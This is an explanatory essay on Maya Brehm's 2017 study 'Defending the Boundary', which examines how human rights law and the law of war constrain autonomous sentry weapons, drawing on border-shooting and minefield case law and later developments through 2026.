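# Maya Brehm's "Defending the Boundary" (2017) on Autonomous Weapons under International Law

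## What is "Defending the Boundary", and what question does it ask?

Maya Brehm's *Defending the Boundary* is a 71-page study of the international law on autonomous weapon systems (AWS), which are weapons that detect, select and attack targets without further human intervention once someone switches them on. Brehm wrote it as a researcher at the Geneva Academy of International Humanitarian Law and Human Rights, which published it in May 2017 as its ninth Academy Briefing. The Swiss foreign ministry supported the research, though the views are Brehm's own. Brehm also condensed the findings into a five-page research brief for policy makers and advocacy groups.

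The study came out as states were moving from informal to formal talks on autonomous weapons. Since 2014 they had held three informal meetings in Geneva under the 1980 Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a UN treaty that bans or restricts particular arms. In December 2016 they set up a Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) to take the talks further. In the launch notice, the Geneva Academy's *Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2017), Brehm said the study was timely partly because governments disagreed about when autonomous weapons would be lawful and whether new law was needed. Switzerland was debating the issue too, with two motions in parliament calling for an international ban on fully autonomous weapons.

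Brehm openly counts herself among the writers who see AWS as part of a longer trend towards automated killing and who doubt that the weapons are inevitable. Readers may want to bear these views in mind, but her legal argument does not depend on them.

### Two bodies of law on force

International humanitarian law (IHL), the law of war, limits how the parties to an armed conflict may fight. International human rights law (IHRL) protects individuals against abuse of state power, in peace and in war. The two have quite different rules on when a state's agents may kill.

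Under IHRL, law-enforcement rules apply. They allow potentially lethal force only as a last resort against an imminent threat to life, though lawyers disagree about the exact threshold, for instance whether a threat of serious injury is enough. A border guard may shoot a man who is about to shoot a colleague if nothing milder will stop him, but may not shoot him merely for crossing the border. The state must also plan operations to minimize killing, equip its forces to use less-than-lethal force, and investigate deaths.

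The conduct-of-hostilities rules of IHL require fighters to direct attacks only at combatants and military objects (distinction), refrain from attacks that would do excessive harm to civilians (proportionality), and take feasible precautions. A soldier may shoot enemy soldiers because of their status, even when they are threatening nobody at that moment. Brehm accepts a further limit, from 2009 guidance by the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), that fighters may cause no more death or destruction than a legitimate military purpose actually requires in the circumstances.

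IHL usually gives soldiers more freedom to kill than police officers have, but it absolutely forbids direct attacks on protected groups such as civilians. The police, by contrast, may in principle use lethal force against anyone if that is absolutely necessary for a legitimate purpose.

IHRL also continues to apply during armed conflict. Soldiers who disperse a riot during a conflict are exercising state authority but not conducting hostilities, so law-enforcement rules govern what they do. When soldiers do fight, IHRL applies alongside IHL, but a death that results from a lawful act of war does not count as an arbitrary killing.

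Most legal writing on AWS before 2017 overlooked this overlap. Scholars asked whether such weapons could comply with the rules of combat, above all whether they could distinguish soldiers from civilians. Brehm suggests this was because commentators pictured the weapons being used on a battlefield, not by police, and because the CCW covers only means of warfare. Christof Heyns, a former UN Special Rapporteur on extrajudicial killings, had already written about AWS in policing, as had Amnesty International and Human Rights Watch. Brehm's contribution was to treat the choice between the two bodies of law as a separate question.

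Brehm answers that IHL is never the only law that applies to an AWS and is often not the main one. The second claim is hard to dispute, because IHL has nothing to regulate where there is no armed conflict, and even in a conflict its targeting rules cover only the fighting. The first claim depends on IHRL still binding a state while it fights. Brehm takes this as a premise and calls it widely recognized, but not every government accepts it in full. The United States, for example, rejects the view that the main UN treaty on civil and political rights binds it outside its own territory. Brehm replies that customary law, which binds all states, protects life on almost the same terms as the treaties. If the treaties did not apply abroad, victims there would mainly lose a court or committee to complain to.

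How much room there is to use an AWS depends heavily on which rules govern. IHL lets soldiers target people and objects by category, so it leaves some room for a machine that recognizes categories. IHRL ties force to what a particular person is doing at a particular moment, which leaves very little room. It can be hard to tell which rules govern a given shot. Brehm identifies three open disputes: whether firing an AWS abroad is enough to bring the victim within the state's jurisdiction, whether an AWS could start an international armed conflict "on its own", and when its fire counts as part of the hostilities in a war already under way.

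### The guns at the border

States have never agreed on what an autonomous weapon system (AWS) is, and Brehm thought in 2017 that a tight definition might do more harm than good. She describes an AWS schematically as a weapon system with sensors, algorithms and effectors. The sensors (infrared, radar, video) pick up objects and movement. The algorithms track what the sensors find, classify it, and may compare it with target types in a database. The effector is the gun or munition. A communication link lets people interact with the system. The description excludes self-driving cars because they don't attack anything, and remote-controlled drones because a person chooses their targets.

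The ICRC used a similar definition at an expert meeting in March 2016. According to the ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2016), some participants objected that a definition based on selecting and attacking targets includes weapons that states already consider lawful, and is too broad to use for regulation. Brehm adds that it is often unclear where an AWS begins and ends, because its parts may be in different places and some of them are only software.

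To keep the discussion concrete, Brehm concentrates on the "sentry-AWS", which guards a border, a perimeter or a closed area. Its supporters present it as defensive and limited, and therefore acceptable from the start, whereas hardly anyone defends armed robots that hunt people across open country. Brehm thus tests her argument on the case that looks easiest for supporters to defend. At a border, it is also often disputed whether the person approaching is an enemy or a trespasser, and the answer determines which of the two sets of rules applies. An anti-tank weapon in open combat raises no such doubt, so her findings about border guns apply to it only in part.

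Brehm's main examples are two existing systems. The South Korean company DoDaam makes the Super aEgis II, a gun turret that it advertises as able to detect a person at 3 kilometres by day and 2.2 kilometres by night. Buyers can arm it with weapons ranging from a heavy machine gun or grenade launcher to anti-aircraft missiles. An operator sets the area it scans, and it can issue a warning before an attack. Brehm places it in the Demilitarized Zone (DMZ) between the two Koreas, but an undated report on the trade site Army Technology called its deployment on that border unconfirmed. The other system is Sentry Tech, which Israel uses along its border with Gaza. It links sensors to fixed weapon stations with machine guns, and a newer variant fires anti-tank missiles.

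The same products are also used far from any front. According to press reports that Brehm cites, the Super aEgis II guarded three airbases in the United Arab Emirates, the royal palace in Abu Dhabi, and a number of airports, power plants and pipelines. This is probably the best practical evidence for her thesis, because the law of war doesn't apply to a gun guarding a power plant in peacetime.

In 2017 Brehm found that none of these sentry systems selected and attacked targets without direct human intervention. At the Gaza border, an operator had to verify the target through the station's camera and pull the trigger. The first version of the Super aEgis II could fire by itself, but this made customers uneasy, so DoDaam changed it to require an operator to unlock the gun. Its engineers described the requirement as temporary. Speakers at the ICRC meeting had also reported that Sentry Tech and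 the Korean sentry guns fired only by remote control. Some defences against incoming munitions, however, already fired by themselves. The experts at the meeting discussed one of these, Trophy, an Israeli system that protects armoured vehicles and, once active, fires at approaching rocket-propelled grenades.

Reports from 2026 describe more sentry guns than before, still with a person at the trigger. In June of that year, Israel put up tall cranes carrying machine guns inside Gaza. Drawing on human rights groups and local journalists, *Israel Installs Cranes Equipped With Unmanned Machine Guns to Kill Gazans* (Carroll, 2026) reported 23 of these cranes and described the guns as remotely operated. According to The New Arab's *Civilians in Gaza reportedly under fire from 'killer cranes' deployed by Israel*, the Palestinian Centre for Human Rights located the cranes behind the "yellow line",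 which separates Israeli-held Gaza from the rest. Unicef, the UN children's agency, said a shot from one of them had hit a 12-year-old girl in her tent. The word "automatic" in the headline of *Automatic machineguns on cranes threaten death from above for Gazans* (Mohanna and Bigot, 2026) is not evidence of autonomy, because it is also the ordinary word for a gun that keeps firing while someone holds the trigger.

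Soldiers enforce the same line with other weapons. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that Israeli troops had killed people who approached or crossed it, including children who seemed unaware of it. It also reported that some soldiers spoke of orders to kill anyone who crossed. The army says it fires on people it believes to be militants threatening its troops. Brehm's question about borders applies here, even though no autonomous weapon is involved.

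Other recent plans for the two borders are more modest. The Jerusalem Post's *Military begins installing new technology, infrastructure along Gaza border* (November 2026) lists improvements to the Gaza fence, including stronger gates, defences against low-flying drones and preparations for better early warning, but no sentry guns. In Korea, the army chief, General Kim Kyu-ha, wants to send robots and drones into the DMZ for reconnaissance and search after a mine injured three soldiers there in September 2026. He wants thorough testing first, because a stray machine could cross the demarcation line and cause an incident (Bahk, 2026, *Army chief proposes deploying robots in DMZ in talks with Brunson*).

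This doesn't rule out that a sentry gun somewhere already fires by itself. The history of the Super aEgis II suggests that the same turret can be an AWS or not depending only on whether an operator must authorize it to fire, which outsiders can't easily check.

### Why the duties stay with people

Brehm's argument rests on the premise that legal duties bind human beings. A sentry gun can match a heat signature against a library and fire, but in Brehm's view this is calculation and involves no legal judgement. The gun is an artefact without intentions, and nobody can sensibly hold it to account.

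There is broad agreement that duties bind people. The US Department of Defense writes in its *Law of War Manual* that the rules on attacks impose obligations on persons, not weapons. The claim about judgement is more contested. The roboticist Ronald Arkin wrote in 2007 that robots could behave more ethically than human soldiers can. Two Dutch advisory bodies predicted in 2015 that autonomous weapons would be unable to apply IHL independently for at least ten years, which implies that some day they might. Brehm answers that applying law means interpreting it, so someone has to decide what an open-ended norm means for particular facts, in a way that others can accept. She cites the lawyers Eliav Lieblich and Eyal Benvenisti, who find it easy to imagine a computer calculating a shell's path but very hard to imagine it weighing proportionality.

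Better machines may weaken the claim about judgement, but they don't affect the claim about legal duties. Even if a sentry gun never misclassified anyone, the commander who switched it on would still have those duties and would need to know enough about what it would do to carry them out.

Autonomy reduces that knowledge. The user of an AWS cannot foresee each target, or the precise time and place of each shot. The system works from a model of its surroundings, and its behaviour becomes unpredictable when the surroundings change in ways the model does not cover. Systems that learn or act in swarms are even harder to predict.

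This led to the demand for "meaningful human control". The earliest document Brehm cites for the phrase is a memorandum that Article 36, a British campaign group, wrote for CCW delegates in November 2013. The phrase spread quickly, and in 2015 the African Commission on Human and Peoples' Rights' guidance on the right to life made it a condition of any machine autonomy in selecting human targets. By 2016, as the ICRC noted, government experts broadly agreed that people must keep "meaningful", "appropriate" or "effective" control, but they were much less clear about what kind and how much. Brehm interprets the phrase in legal terms to mean that the people who use an AWS must have both the opportunity and the capacity to assess whether they are complying with the law and to take every step it requires of them, including preventive and remedial ones.

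Such control need not be absolute, and Brehm uses landmines to show why. Nobody chooses when a mine goes off or who sets it off. Under a 1996 CCW protocol, states that lay mines must instead exercise control in other ways, by recording where the mines are, fencing and marking the area, using technical means to make the mines inoperable, and clearing them after a set time. People thus decide where the mines operate and for how long. One could imagine similar rules for a sentry gun, with a marked zone and a time limit.

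But a number of states came to think that these limits did not control the harm to people's lives and livelihoods, and in 1997 they adopted a treaty that bans anti-personnel mines outright. Supporters of AWS can cite the protocol, and opponents can cite the ban. Brehm draws the narrower lesson that states already accept weapons that act "on their own" within bounds of space and time, and that they have changed their minds before about where those bounds should lie.

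## What does human rights law require of an autonomous weapon?

Brehm bases her rule for policing on human rights court rulings about landmines and about soldiers who shot people at guarded lines. She calls it a duty to "individuate" force, which means that anyone who uses potentially lethal force must be able to justify it by what the person targeted is doing at that moment. That person's membership in a class, such as intruders or fugitives, is not enough.

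None of the rulings concerns a weapon that picks its own targets, so Brehm has to argue by analogy. Most of them come from the European Court of Human Rights, which hears complaints against states that have joined the European Convention on Human Rights. South Korea, Israel and the United States have not joined that convention, but they have joined the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights. The UN Human Rights Committee, which monitors the Covenant, applies much the same last-resort test in General Comment 36 (2019), its commentary on the right to life. The basic rule is therefore not just European, though the finer points that Brehm takes from the European Court are harder to apply elsewhere.

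### From minefields to individuated force

Between 1949 and 1961 about two and a half million people left East Germany for the West. To stop more from leaving, the East German government built the Berlin Wall in August 1961 and fortified the rest of the border with anti-personnel mines and "automatic-fire systems". These systems were fragmentation mines on the fence that went off when someone touched a trip-wire, though many people imagined robot guns. The Strasbourg court heard evidence that gunfire and mines had killed at least 916 people trying to leave (Eggleston, 2001). After reunification, German courts convicted the former leaders Fritz Streletz, Heinz Kessler and Egon Krenz of intentional homicide for their indirect part in such deaths (*Victors' Justice*, 2001).

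The three complained to the European Court of Human Rights, which ruled against them in March 2001. The Court found that the mines and automatic-fire systems, with their "automatic and indiscriminate effect", flagrantly infringed human rights, as did the guards' orders to "annihilate" border violators. The Convention allows lethal force only to protect someone from violence, make an arrest or put down a riot, and the killings served none of these purposes. Brehm stresses that the Court objected to the categorical nature of the whole policy and did not judge the mines in isolation.

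The former head of East Germany's border troops, Klaus Dieter Baumgarten, made a similar complaint to the UN Human Rights Committee. He argued that international law did not forbid the mines, that they lay in military exclusion zones behind high fences and warning signs, and that everyone knew the danger. Brehm notes that supporters of sentry guns in the Korean Demilitarized Zone make a closely similar argument, saying that anyone who gets in must be an enemy. The Committee also rejected the complaint, but it ruled only on retroactive punishment and discrimination, not on the mines.

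*Streletz* is a weaker precedent than it looks. The Court had to decide whether Germany had punished the leaders under criminal law that did not exist when they acted, and Oxman and Rudolf (2001), in *Streletz, Kessler and Krenz v. Germany and K.-H. W. v. Germany*, describe the holding in those terms. The Court's remarks about mines were a step towards that decision. It also mattered greatly to the judges that the East German border locked in almost an entire population, which a fence around an airbase does not do.

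*Paşa and Erkan Erol v. Turkey* (2006) dealt directly with the right to life. Turkish forces had laid mines around their station, on land where villagers grazed their animals. Nine-year-old Erkan Erol went in after his sheep and lost a leg. The Court accepted that the mines were there to protect the station and that nobody had meant to harm the boy. The army had put up a fence and warning signs and had told the villagers about the mines. But Harvard Law School's *Anti-Personnel Mines Case Decided by ECtHR* (2006) reported that the judges unanimously found Turkey had violated his right to life by not doing enough to keep civilians out. The Council of Europe's *Resolution CM/ResDH(2011)168* (2011), which closed the case, recalls that safety measures were particularly important on pasture that villagers used regularly.

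Brehm infers that a state whose weapon can hit anyone who enters an area must effectively keep out everyone it may not lawfully kill. She doubts that states can do this in practice, since North Korean defectors and, once, a South Korean civilian have made it through even the Korean demilitarized zone. But she accepts that human rights law does not completely rule out automated kill zones.

A later ruling by the same Court, *Sarıhan v. Turkey*, gives states more room than Brehm allows. The Court decided it in December 2016, five months before her study came out, but she does not discuss it. Erkan Sarıhan, aged 12, was herding sheep in a minefield 150 metres from his village when a mine he was playing with exploded and injured his face, hands and chest. The minefield belonged to a nearby army post and had barbed wire and warning signs around it. The Court found no violation. A military inquiry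 had blamed the parents for not telling their son about the mines, according to the Hürriyet Daily News' *Euro Court finds Turkey rightful in mine zone incident*. *Trivializing anti-personnel mines and ignoring childness* (2017), on the academic blog Strasbourg Observers, called the judgment "astonishingly laconic". The judgment still means that a fence and warning signs are sometimes enough, and a government defending a sentry gun could cite it.

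But Brehm's main argument applies with or without a fence. Suppose a sentry gun could reliably tell a violent criminal from a lost shepherd. Brehm argues that the criminal still has a right to life, so the state may kill him only if he poses an imminent threat, even if he would otherwise escape.

Her evidence for this comes from Cyprus, where a UN-monitored buffer zone has separated the Greek Cypriot and Turkish Cypriot communities since 1974. In the European Court of Human Rights' *Case of Kakoulli v. Turkey* (2005), Turkish soldiers shot and killed a Greek Cypriot, Petros Kakoulli, who had crossed the ceasefire line while gathering snails. In *Kallis and Androulla Panayi v. Turkey* (2009), the man killed was a Cypriot guard who had stepped over the line to greet his Turkish counterpart. Turkey lost both cases. Brehm reads them together to mean that soldiers must still judge whether lethal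 force is absolutely necessary when someone is in a forbidden zone, ignores a warning, seems to carry a weapon or wears the other side's uniform, all signs that a simple sentry gun would look for.

The phrase Brehm relies on most, "the ability to assess all parameters", also comes from *Kakoulli*. The Court expected people using lethal force to keep this ability, even where the force may be justified as a last resort, and to organize their actions to minimize the risk to life. An AWS fires based on a decision that people made earlier about a type of situation. The person it targets is, in Brehm's words, "factored into a predetermined process", and nobody considers him in real time. She concludes that in law enforcement a human being must be constantly, actively and personally engaged in every use of force.

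This reasoning has a gap. The Cyprus cases require an individual assessment, but the judges had no reason to ask whether a machine could make it. A gun that fired at anything warm inside a fence would clearly fail this requirement. A system would less clearly fail if it fired only when it detected a man raising a rifle at a guard and had no milder way to stop him. To exclude that system, Brehm needs her earlier premise that applying law requires human judgement. Readers who reject that premise can accept everything she says about the cases without accepting her conclusion.

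Brehm leaves one possibility open in a footnote. Christof Heyns had imagined a hostage-taker who shows himself too briefly for a police sniper to react, though a system with facial recognition might fire in time. Brehm thinks this could be lawful if the system worked within very narrow limits of time and space, under constant human supervision, and was certain not to hit a brother who looked like the hostage-taker or a hostage forced to hold a gun. People would already have decided that this man may be shot in that situation, and the system would only determine when to fire.

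### A gun at a power plant

A sentry-AWS might guard a power plant in peacetime, and customers have reportedly installed the Super aEgis II at such sites. If a man climbs the fence, the state may keep him out, and if the plant is nuclear it may even have a duty to. But human rights law does not allow the state to kill just to keep people out, and Brehm considers an automated kill zone around a power plant grossly disproportionate.

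The man might be a thief, a protester, a drunk or a saboteur with a bomb. Lethal force may be lawful if he is about to detonate a bomb that would kill the night shift and nothing milder would stop him. Someone therefore has to find out what he is doing, warn him if there is time, and notice if he turns back. The state must also plan its security well in advance so that it seldom needs to shoot, for example by installing stronger fences or keeping a patrol nearby.

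Brehm adds that a sentry gun keeps guards out of danger, which removes "a key justification" for shooting. This is true when only the guards are at risk, but shooting may still be justified to protect the night shift, whose lives may depend on stopping the bomber. Her argument also applies to a remote-controlled gun, whose operator is just as safe, so it is more an argument against killing from a distance than against autonomy.

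The plant's owners might reply that they will load the gun with pepper balls. Manufacturers already sell robots for this purpose. The US patrol robot SCOUT used pepper spray on an intruder in a demonstration after he ignored its controller's commands, and the maker of another robot, RiotBot, advertises more than 700 rounds of pepper-powder ammunition a minute. Brehm argues that the need for human control stays essentially the same, for several reasons:

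- Weapons sold as "non-lethal" can kill, depending on how people use them and whom they hit. In one Turkish case a tear-gas grenade killed a demonstrator, and the Strasbourg court described the shot in a single paragraph as both "lethal force" and "potentially lethal force".
- Serious injury can amount to inhuman or degrading treatment even if the victim survives.
- Stopping a person restricts freedom of movement, and holding them even for a very short time can amount to detention, which gives the state further duties. Under the European Convention the difference is one of degree, so someone must watch how long the measure lasts and how severe it becomes.

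A case from Azerbaijan illustrates the last point. Border officers held an airport passenger because of a mistake in a database. An official intervened and corrected the mistake in time, and the Court found that the passenger had not been deprived of his liberty. A robot that relied on the database would have kept holding him.

How mild a weapon is affects when the state may use force. Guards may restrain a trespasser in many situations where they could never shoot him, and nobody demands a human operator for an automatic gate that merely stays shut. Brehm claims only that the lawfulness of a coercive measure depends on facts about the individual, and that labelling ammunition as less lethal does not establish those facts.

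### How a machine chooses its target

Brehm's first argument is about whether a given shot is lawful. Her second is about how a machine selects its target, and it would apply even if the machine happened to shoot the right person.

An AWS that looks for certain people must first watch everyone. Courts have accepted that states may spy on people to prevent terrorism, but only within strict limits. The EU's Court of Justice held in December 2016 that the fight against terrorism cannot by itself justify storing everyone's phone and internet traffic data. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, German police looked for terrorist "sleepers" by searching data on 200,000 to 300,000 people by age, sex, religion, country of birth and similar criteria. Germany's Constitutional Court ruled in 2006 that such a search required a concrete threat, not just a general fear of terrorism.

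The next step is profiling, where a system infers from some of a person's characteristics that he probably has others, such as links to an armed group. The person then bears the consequences of what other people with similar data did. In *Shimovolos v. Russia* (2011), the Strasbourg court condemned the police treatment of a human rights activist whose name was in a database of "potential extremists". His membership of a human rights organization could not by itself justify arresting him. Brehm argues that a profile too weak to justify an arrest certainly cannot justify a shooting. Profiling can also be discriminatory, because a machine that learns from past data reproduces the prejudices in that data.

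No such system is always right, so its designers must decide how many false matches to tolerate. Brehm sees a moral difference between this and the inaccuracy of artillery, because a gunner knows that some shells will miss, whereas the designer of an AWS accepts in advance that it will select some of the wrong people. The contrast is less sharp than she suggests, since armies also know roughly how widely their shells scatter, and human guards misjudge people at some rate even if nobody has recorded it. The machine differs in that somebody chose its error rate and could have chosen a lower one, and a court can at least examine that choice.

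Brehm compares autonomous weapons to mandatory death sentences because she sees the same "calculated blindness" to the individual in both. In *Woodson v. North Carolina* (1976), the US Supreme Court struck down a law that imposed death automatically for certain murders, because it treated the convicted as "members of a faceless, undifferentiated mass". India's Supreme Court and the Inter-American Commission on Human Rights have also rejected automatic death sentences.

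But punishment differs from defence. A judge is punishing a past crime and has months to weigh the prisoner's guilt and any mitigating circumstances. A guard who shoots a gunman is trying to save a life in the next second, and the gunman's unhappy childhood has no bearing on whether the guard may shoot. Brehm acknowledges in passing that such killing is not about "rendering justice". The comparison with the death penalty still supports the more modest point that killing is irreversible and that applying a rule which ignores the facts of the case will kill people who should have been spared. The Cyprus cases already establish this for defensive force, so her argument loses little without the comparison.

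The last part of the process argument is the strongest. When state agents kill someone, the state must conduct an independent investigation that can determine whether the force was justified and who was responsible. Brehm reasons that if nobody can explain why a weapon fired, such an investigation is impossible from the outset, so using the weapon violates the right to life. She also proposes that people living within range of an autonomous weapon could challenge its deployment before anyone dies. She bases this on *Roman Zakharov v. Russia* (2015), in which the European Court of Human Rights let a man challenge secret phone tapping without proving that the state had listened to him, because the law exposed everybody to tapping and offered no effective remedy.

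A defender of AWS could answer that machines keep better records than frightened guards do. Israeli control centres, for instance, reportedly film the whole area covered by the Sentry Tech guns on the Gaza border. A recording may show whether the victim held a rifle, even if nobody understands the software. But it will not show why the system mistook a spade for a rifle, or who should be held accountable for the mistake. A recording also does not help if the state withholds it. Brehm cites a report that the Israeli army refused to say how many Palestinians the guns had killed.

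### Victims on the other side of the border

A sentry gun on a border can hit people in the next country, but human rights treaties protect only people within a state's "jurisdiction", which normally means its own territory. The European Court of Human Rights has made exceptions, but when Brehm wrote they were not very consistent with one another.

In *Banković v. Belgium* (2001), the Court refused to hear a case brought by relatives of people killed when NATO bombed a television building in Belgrade. It held that bombing people did not bring them within the jurisdiction of the states responsible. In *Al-Skeini v. United Kingdom* (2011), it found that Britain had jurisdiction over Iraqis killed during British security operations, because Britain was exercising public powers in the area. *Jaloud v. Netherlands* (2014) extended this to a man who died at a checkpoint in Iraq, because the Netherlands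 was asserting authority over people passing through.

Brehm stresses that Dutch soldiers did not man the checkpoint in *Jaloud*. She infers that a state can have jurisdiction without the direct involvement of its agents, which would cover an unattended weapon. But a Dutch officer who had come to the checkpoint fired at the car, so the case gives her inference little support. Her argument about control is better. An AWS can watch an area continuously and strike at once, and people there cannot influence it and perhaps cannot escape it. Some lawyers think that mass surveillance alone gives a state enough control over people abroad to establish jurisdiction. If so, armed surveillance must do so too. Brehm admits that the law was uncertain, partly because an AWS selects a type of target and its user may never know who the victim is.

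The Strasbourg court has since moved closer to Brehm's position, though not consistently. In *Georgia v. Russia (II)* (January 2021), it held that Russia had no jurisdiction over deaths during the five days of active fighting in 2008, because armies fighting for territory in a "context of chaos" do not control the people there. It still required Russia to investigate those deaths. Eight months later, in *Carter v. Russia*, it held Russia responsible for poisoning Alexander Litvinenko in London, because the killers had exercised physical power over his life. In July 2025, in *Ukraine and the Netherlands v. Russia*, it found that Russia had jurisdiction over people affected by its military attacks in Ukraine. It reasoned that these attacks were not chaotic, because they were planned and meant to take control of territory.

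A fixed gun that covers the same strip of land every day looks more like the checkpoint in *Jaloud* than like the five-day war in Georgia. The 2025 judgment makes it even harder for a state to argue that firing across a border is not enough to establish jurisdiction. However, the judges tied their reasoning to a long campaign to seize territory, so a single shot from a border gun in peacetime might not be enough.

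In General Comment 36, the Human Rights Committee goes further, taking the view that a state's right-to-life obligations extend to anyone abroad whose life its activities affect in a direct and reasonably foreseeable way. A person within range of a sentry gun would easily meet that test. The Committee's comments carry authority but do not bind states, and the United States still denies that the Covenant applies outside its territory. Brehm's fallback on customary law works for the core ban on arbitrary killing, but it is much harder to show that customary law also contains a right to have an algorithm explained.

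### The case for human control since 2017

General Comment 36 also mentions AWS by name, warning that weapons "lacking in human compassion and judgment" raise difficult questions about the right to life. It says states should not develop or use them, in war or peace, unless it has been established that their use conforms with that right and other international law. This puts the burden of proof on governments, as Brehm wanted, but does not rule out that the weapons could be used lawfully.

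Yuval Shany, who sat on the Committee when it adopted the comment, is careful about how much the comment proves. In *Programmed to Obey*, Shany and Shereshevsky (2025) argue that human rights law offers a firmer basis for requiring human control than the law of war does, and that it could apply even in combat because the law of war does not address the matter. Unlike Brehm, they reason that the law permits soldiers to kill but never obliges them to, so a soldier can always hold fire. George Orwell did so in the Spanish Civil War when he saw an enemy running along a trench holding up his trousers. A machine that fires whenever the law allows would end such mercy. They concede that the duty they argue for is "in doubt", and that the benefits of a machine that complied with the law much better than people do might outweigh it.

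Heyns, in *Autonomous weapons in armed conflict and the right to a dignified life*, would not make that concession. He accepted that soldiers' compliance with the law of war is "appallingly low" and that machines might save lives, but he held that full autonomy would violate the rights to life and dignity even if they did. Kevin Jon Heller, whose objections Shany and Shereshevsky report, replies that anyone who takes soldiers' compassion into account must also consider that some soldiers murder civilians.

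This dispute is mostly about war, where the law already allows a great deal of killing and a more accurate machine might reduce it. It matters less at the power plant, where guards may not shoot anyone who poses no imminent threat. A gun that shot every trespasser there would break the law, however accurate it was.

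## When does the law of war allow more, and what human control must remain?

The law of war permits more than human rights law does, so a government that wants its sentry gun to fire by itself has good reason to say that the law of war governs the gun. Brehm argues that this law applies less often than supporters of autonomous weapons assume, and that even where it applies, people must keep control over every attack.

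### Can a border gun start a war?

Suppose a sentry gun on a peacetime border shoots a guard from the neighbouring country. Most scholars think an international armed conflict can begin as soon as one state uses armed force against another, however briefly, so a single shot might be enough, and soldiers on both sides would then become lawful targets. But a committee of the International Law Association said in 2010 that the violence must be organized and intense.

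Brehm argues that this shot would not be enough to start a war, because no human meant to wage one. She relies on a 2015 doctoral thesis by Djemila Carron, who requires both physical harm and a direct causal link between that harm and a state's intention to fight another state. A state usually shows this intention in the orders it gives its forces. On this view, which the ICRC shares, a mistake does not start a war, and neither does a soldier who exceeds his orders. Carron even doubts that a mine would start one if it exploded long after a state had laid it. Brehm reasons that a gun installed for border control is similarly remote from any decision to attack, so law-enforcement rules still govern its fire. The shot may also break the separate rules on when states may use force against each other.

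Brehm's conclusion covers only guns that a state has not deployed for fighting. It is most convincing if the gun was set to detect smugglers and hit the neighbouring state's guard by mistake. If commanders had set it to fire when it recognized that state's uniform, they would have decided in advance to shoot its soldiers, and it would be hard to call the shooting an accident.

But the neighbouring state cannot see what anyone intended, and Carron concedes that it may justifiably presume the attack was deliberate. If it then deliberately fires back, a real war may follow, a risk Brehm acknowledges. Her legal argument is therefore not much comfort to people who worry that autonomous weapons could start a war by accident.

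It also leaves a possible gap in the guard's protection. IHL does not apply without an armed conflict, and the human rights treaties don't apply either if he was outside the shooting state's jurisdiction. He would still have a customary right to life, but his family might have no court in which to complain about his death. Treating every stray shot as the start of an armed conflict would close the gap, but it would also make his colleagues lawful targets.

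### The purpose of a gun in wartime

During a war, a shot counts as part of the hostilities only if it is designed to help one party to the conflict by harming another, a link lawyers call the "belligerent nexus". Brehm looks for this link in the purpose of the people who activated the gun. If an officer switches it on to defend a base against the enemy, Brehm presumes the link for every later shot. If the authorities installed it to keep trespassers out of a power plant, she does not, and law-enforcement rules continue to apply despite the war.

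She adds that people must control the gun closely enough to be using it as their weapon. She draws on the *Tallinn Manual*, an expert study of the law on cyber warfare, which says that an object counts as a means of warfare only if an attacker controls it. For example, the internet does not become a weapon just because an attack passes through it.

This test gives an awkward result if enemy commandos raid the power plant. Soldiers on guard there could lawfully shoot them on sight, but the operators could not let the gun do so until someone decided to use it against the enemy. Many experts at a 2012 ICRC meeting would have avoided this problem, because they thought the choice of rules depended mainly on the status, function or conduct of the person targeted. Brehm's test is easier to apply in one respect, because the operators know why they switched the gun on but may not know who is coming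 over the fence.

### How large is an attack?

According to much of the scholarship, the rules on distinction, proportionality and precautions apply to each "attack". IHL defines attacks as "acts of violence against the adversary", in offence or defence, but sets no boundary between one attack and the next. That boundary rarely matters for a soldier with a rifle, but for an AWS it determines how often a person has to apply the rules.

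On a narrow reading, a new attack begins every time the weapon selects a target, or perhaps even detects one. The drafters of the 1977 protocol that defines "attack" reportedly took a similar view of mines, thinking that an attack occurred whenever a mine directly endangered someone. On a wide reading, the attack begins when someone activates the weapon and includes everything the weapon might strike. The philosopher Robert Sparrow finds this the natural way to think about launching an AWS. Most commentators also accept that one attack can include a series of engagements, and Britain and several other states made reservations to that effect when they ratified the protocol.

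Suppose an officer activates a sentry gun at a forward base on Monday, and by Sunday it has fired at forty people. If "attack" is read narrowly, these are forty attacks, and someone must check the target and weigh the likely harm to civilians each time. Brehm observes that this leaves "little to no room" for an AWS. If "attack" is read widely, there is one attack, and the officer could make every judgement on Monday, without knowing that a family would return to its farmhouse on Wednesday.

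Brehm says the narrow reading may well be justified, since a mobile AWS with long-range sensors could endanger many more people than a mine. But she does not insist on it, and accepts that one attack can include many shots if people limit its area and duration. Without such limits, an army could call a month of operations across a whole province a single attack and apply the rules only once. She finds some support for limits in IHL's requirement that attackers expect a "definite" military advantage from destroying a target, and a "concrete and direct" one to weigh against civilian harm. Such an advantage is hard to identify for an attack with no boundaries. Still, this is an inference, and neither the treaty nor Brehm gives a maximum duration or area. She suggests that states may need to write explicit restrictions.

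Even strong critics of a ban accept some limits. In *Out of the Loop*, Schmitt and Thurnher (2013), who both taught at the US Naval War College, argue that an AWS that cannot tell civilians from combatants may still be lawful if it operates where there are no civilians. But they say it must then be possible to confine it to an area, and arguably to a period of time, because few places are always empty of civilians.

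### Tanks and people

IHL allows categorical targeting, but some categories are much easier to apply than others. An object is a lawful target if it makes an effective contribution to the enemy's military action and destroying it offers a definite advantage in the circumstances at the time. An enemy tank in a battle usually meets both conditions. Brehm therefore accepts that an AWS could arguably attack objects with the shape and heat signature of enemy tanks if it operated within a small area for a short time.

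The larger the area and the longer the time, the less safe it is to presume this. Schmitt and Thurnher note that destroying a tank far from the front brings less advantage than destroying one that is firing on friendly troops. In the 1970s, states rejected a proposal to list categories of lawful targets and chose the present definition, which requires attackers to consider the context.

The problem is worse with people, because their status can change in seconds. A soldier may not be attacked once he has surrendered or is too badly wounded to fight. A civilian loses protection only while taking a direct part in hostilities. The human-shaped heat signature may look the same before and after either change. Sparrow argues that signs of surrender depend on context and that recognizing them requires interpreting intentions. Brehm concludes that a human must be closely involved when people may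 gain or lose protection from attack.

Tanks have people in them too. Anderson, Reisner and Waxman (2014), in *Adapting the Law of Armed Conflict to Autonomous Weapon Systems*, point out that a ban on "lethal decision making" by machines would leave it unclear whether a machine could target a tank with a soldier inside. A tank's crew can also surrender. Tanks are therefore an easier case mainly because they are easier to identify, and Brehm's limits on time and area are still needed.

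### How often must someone check?

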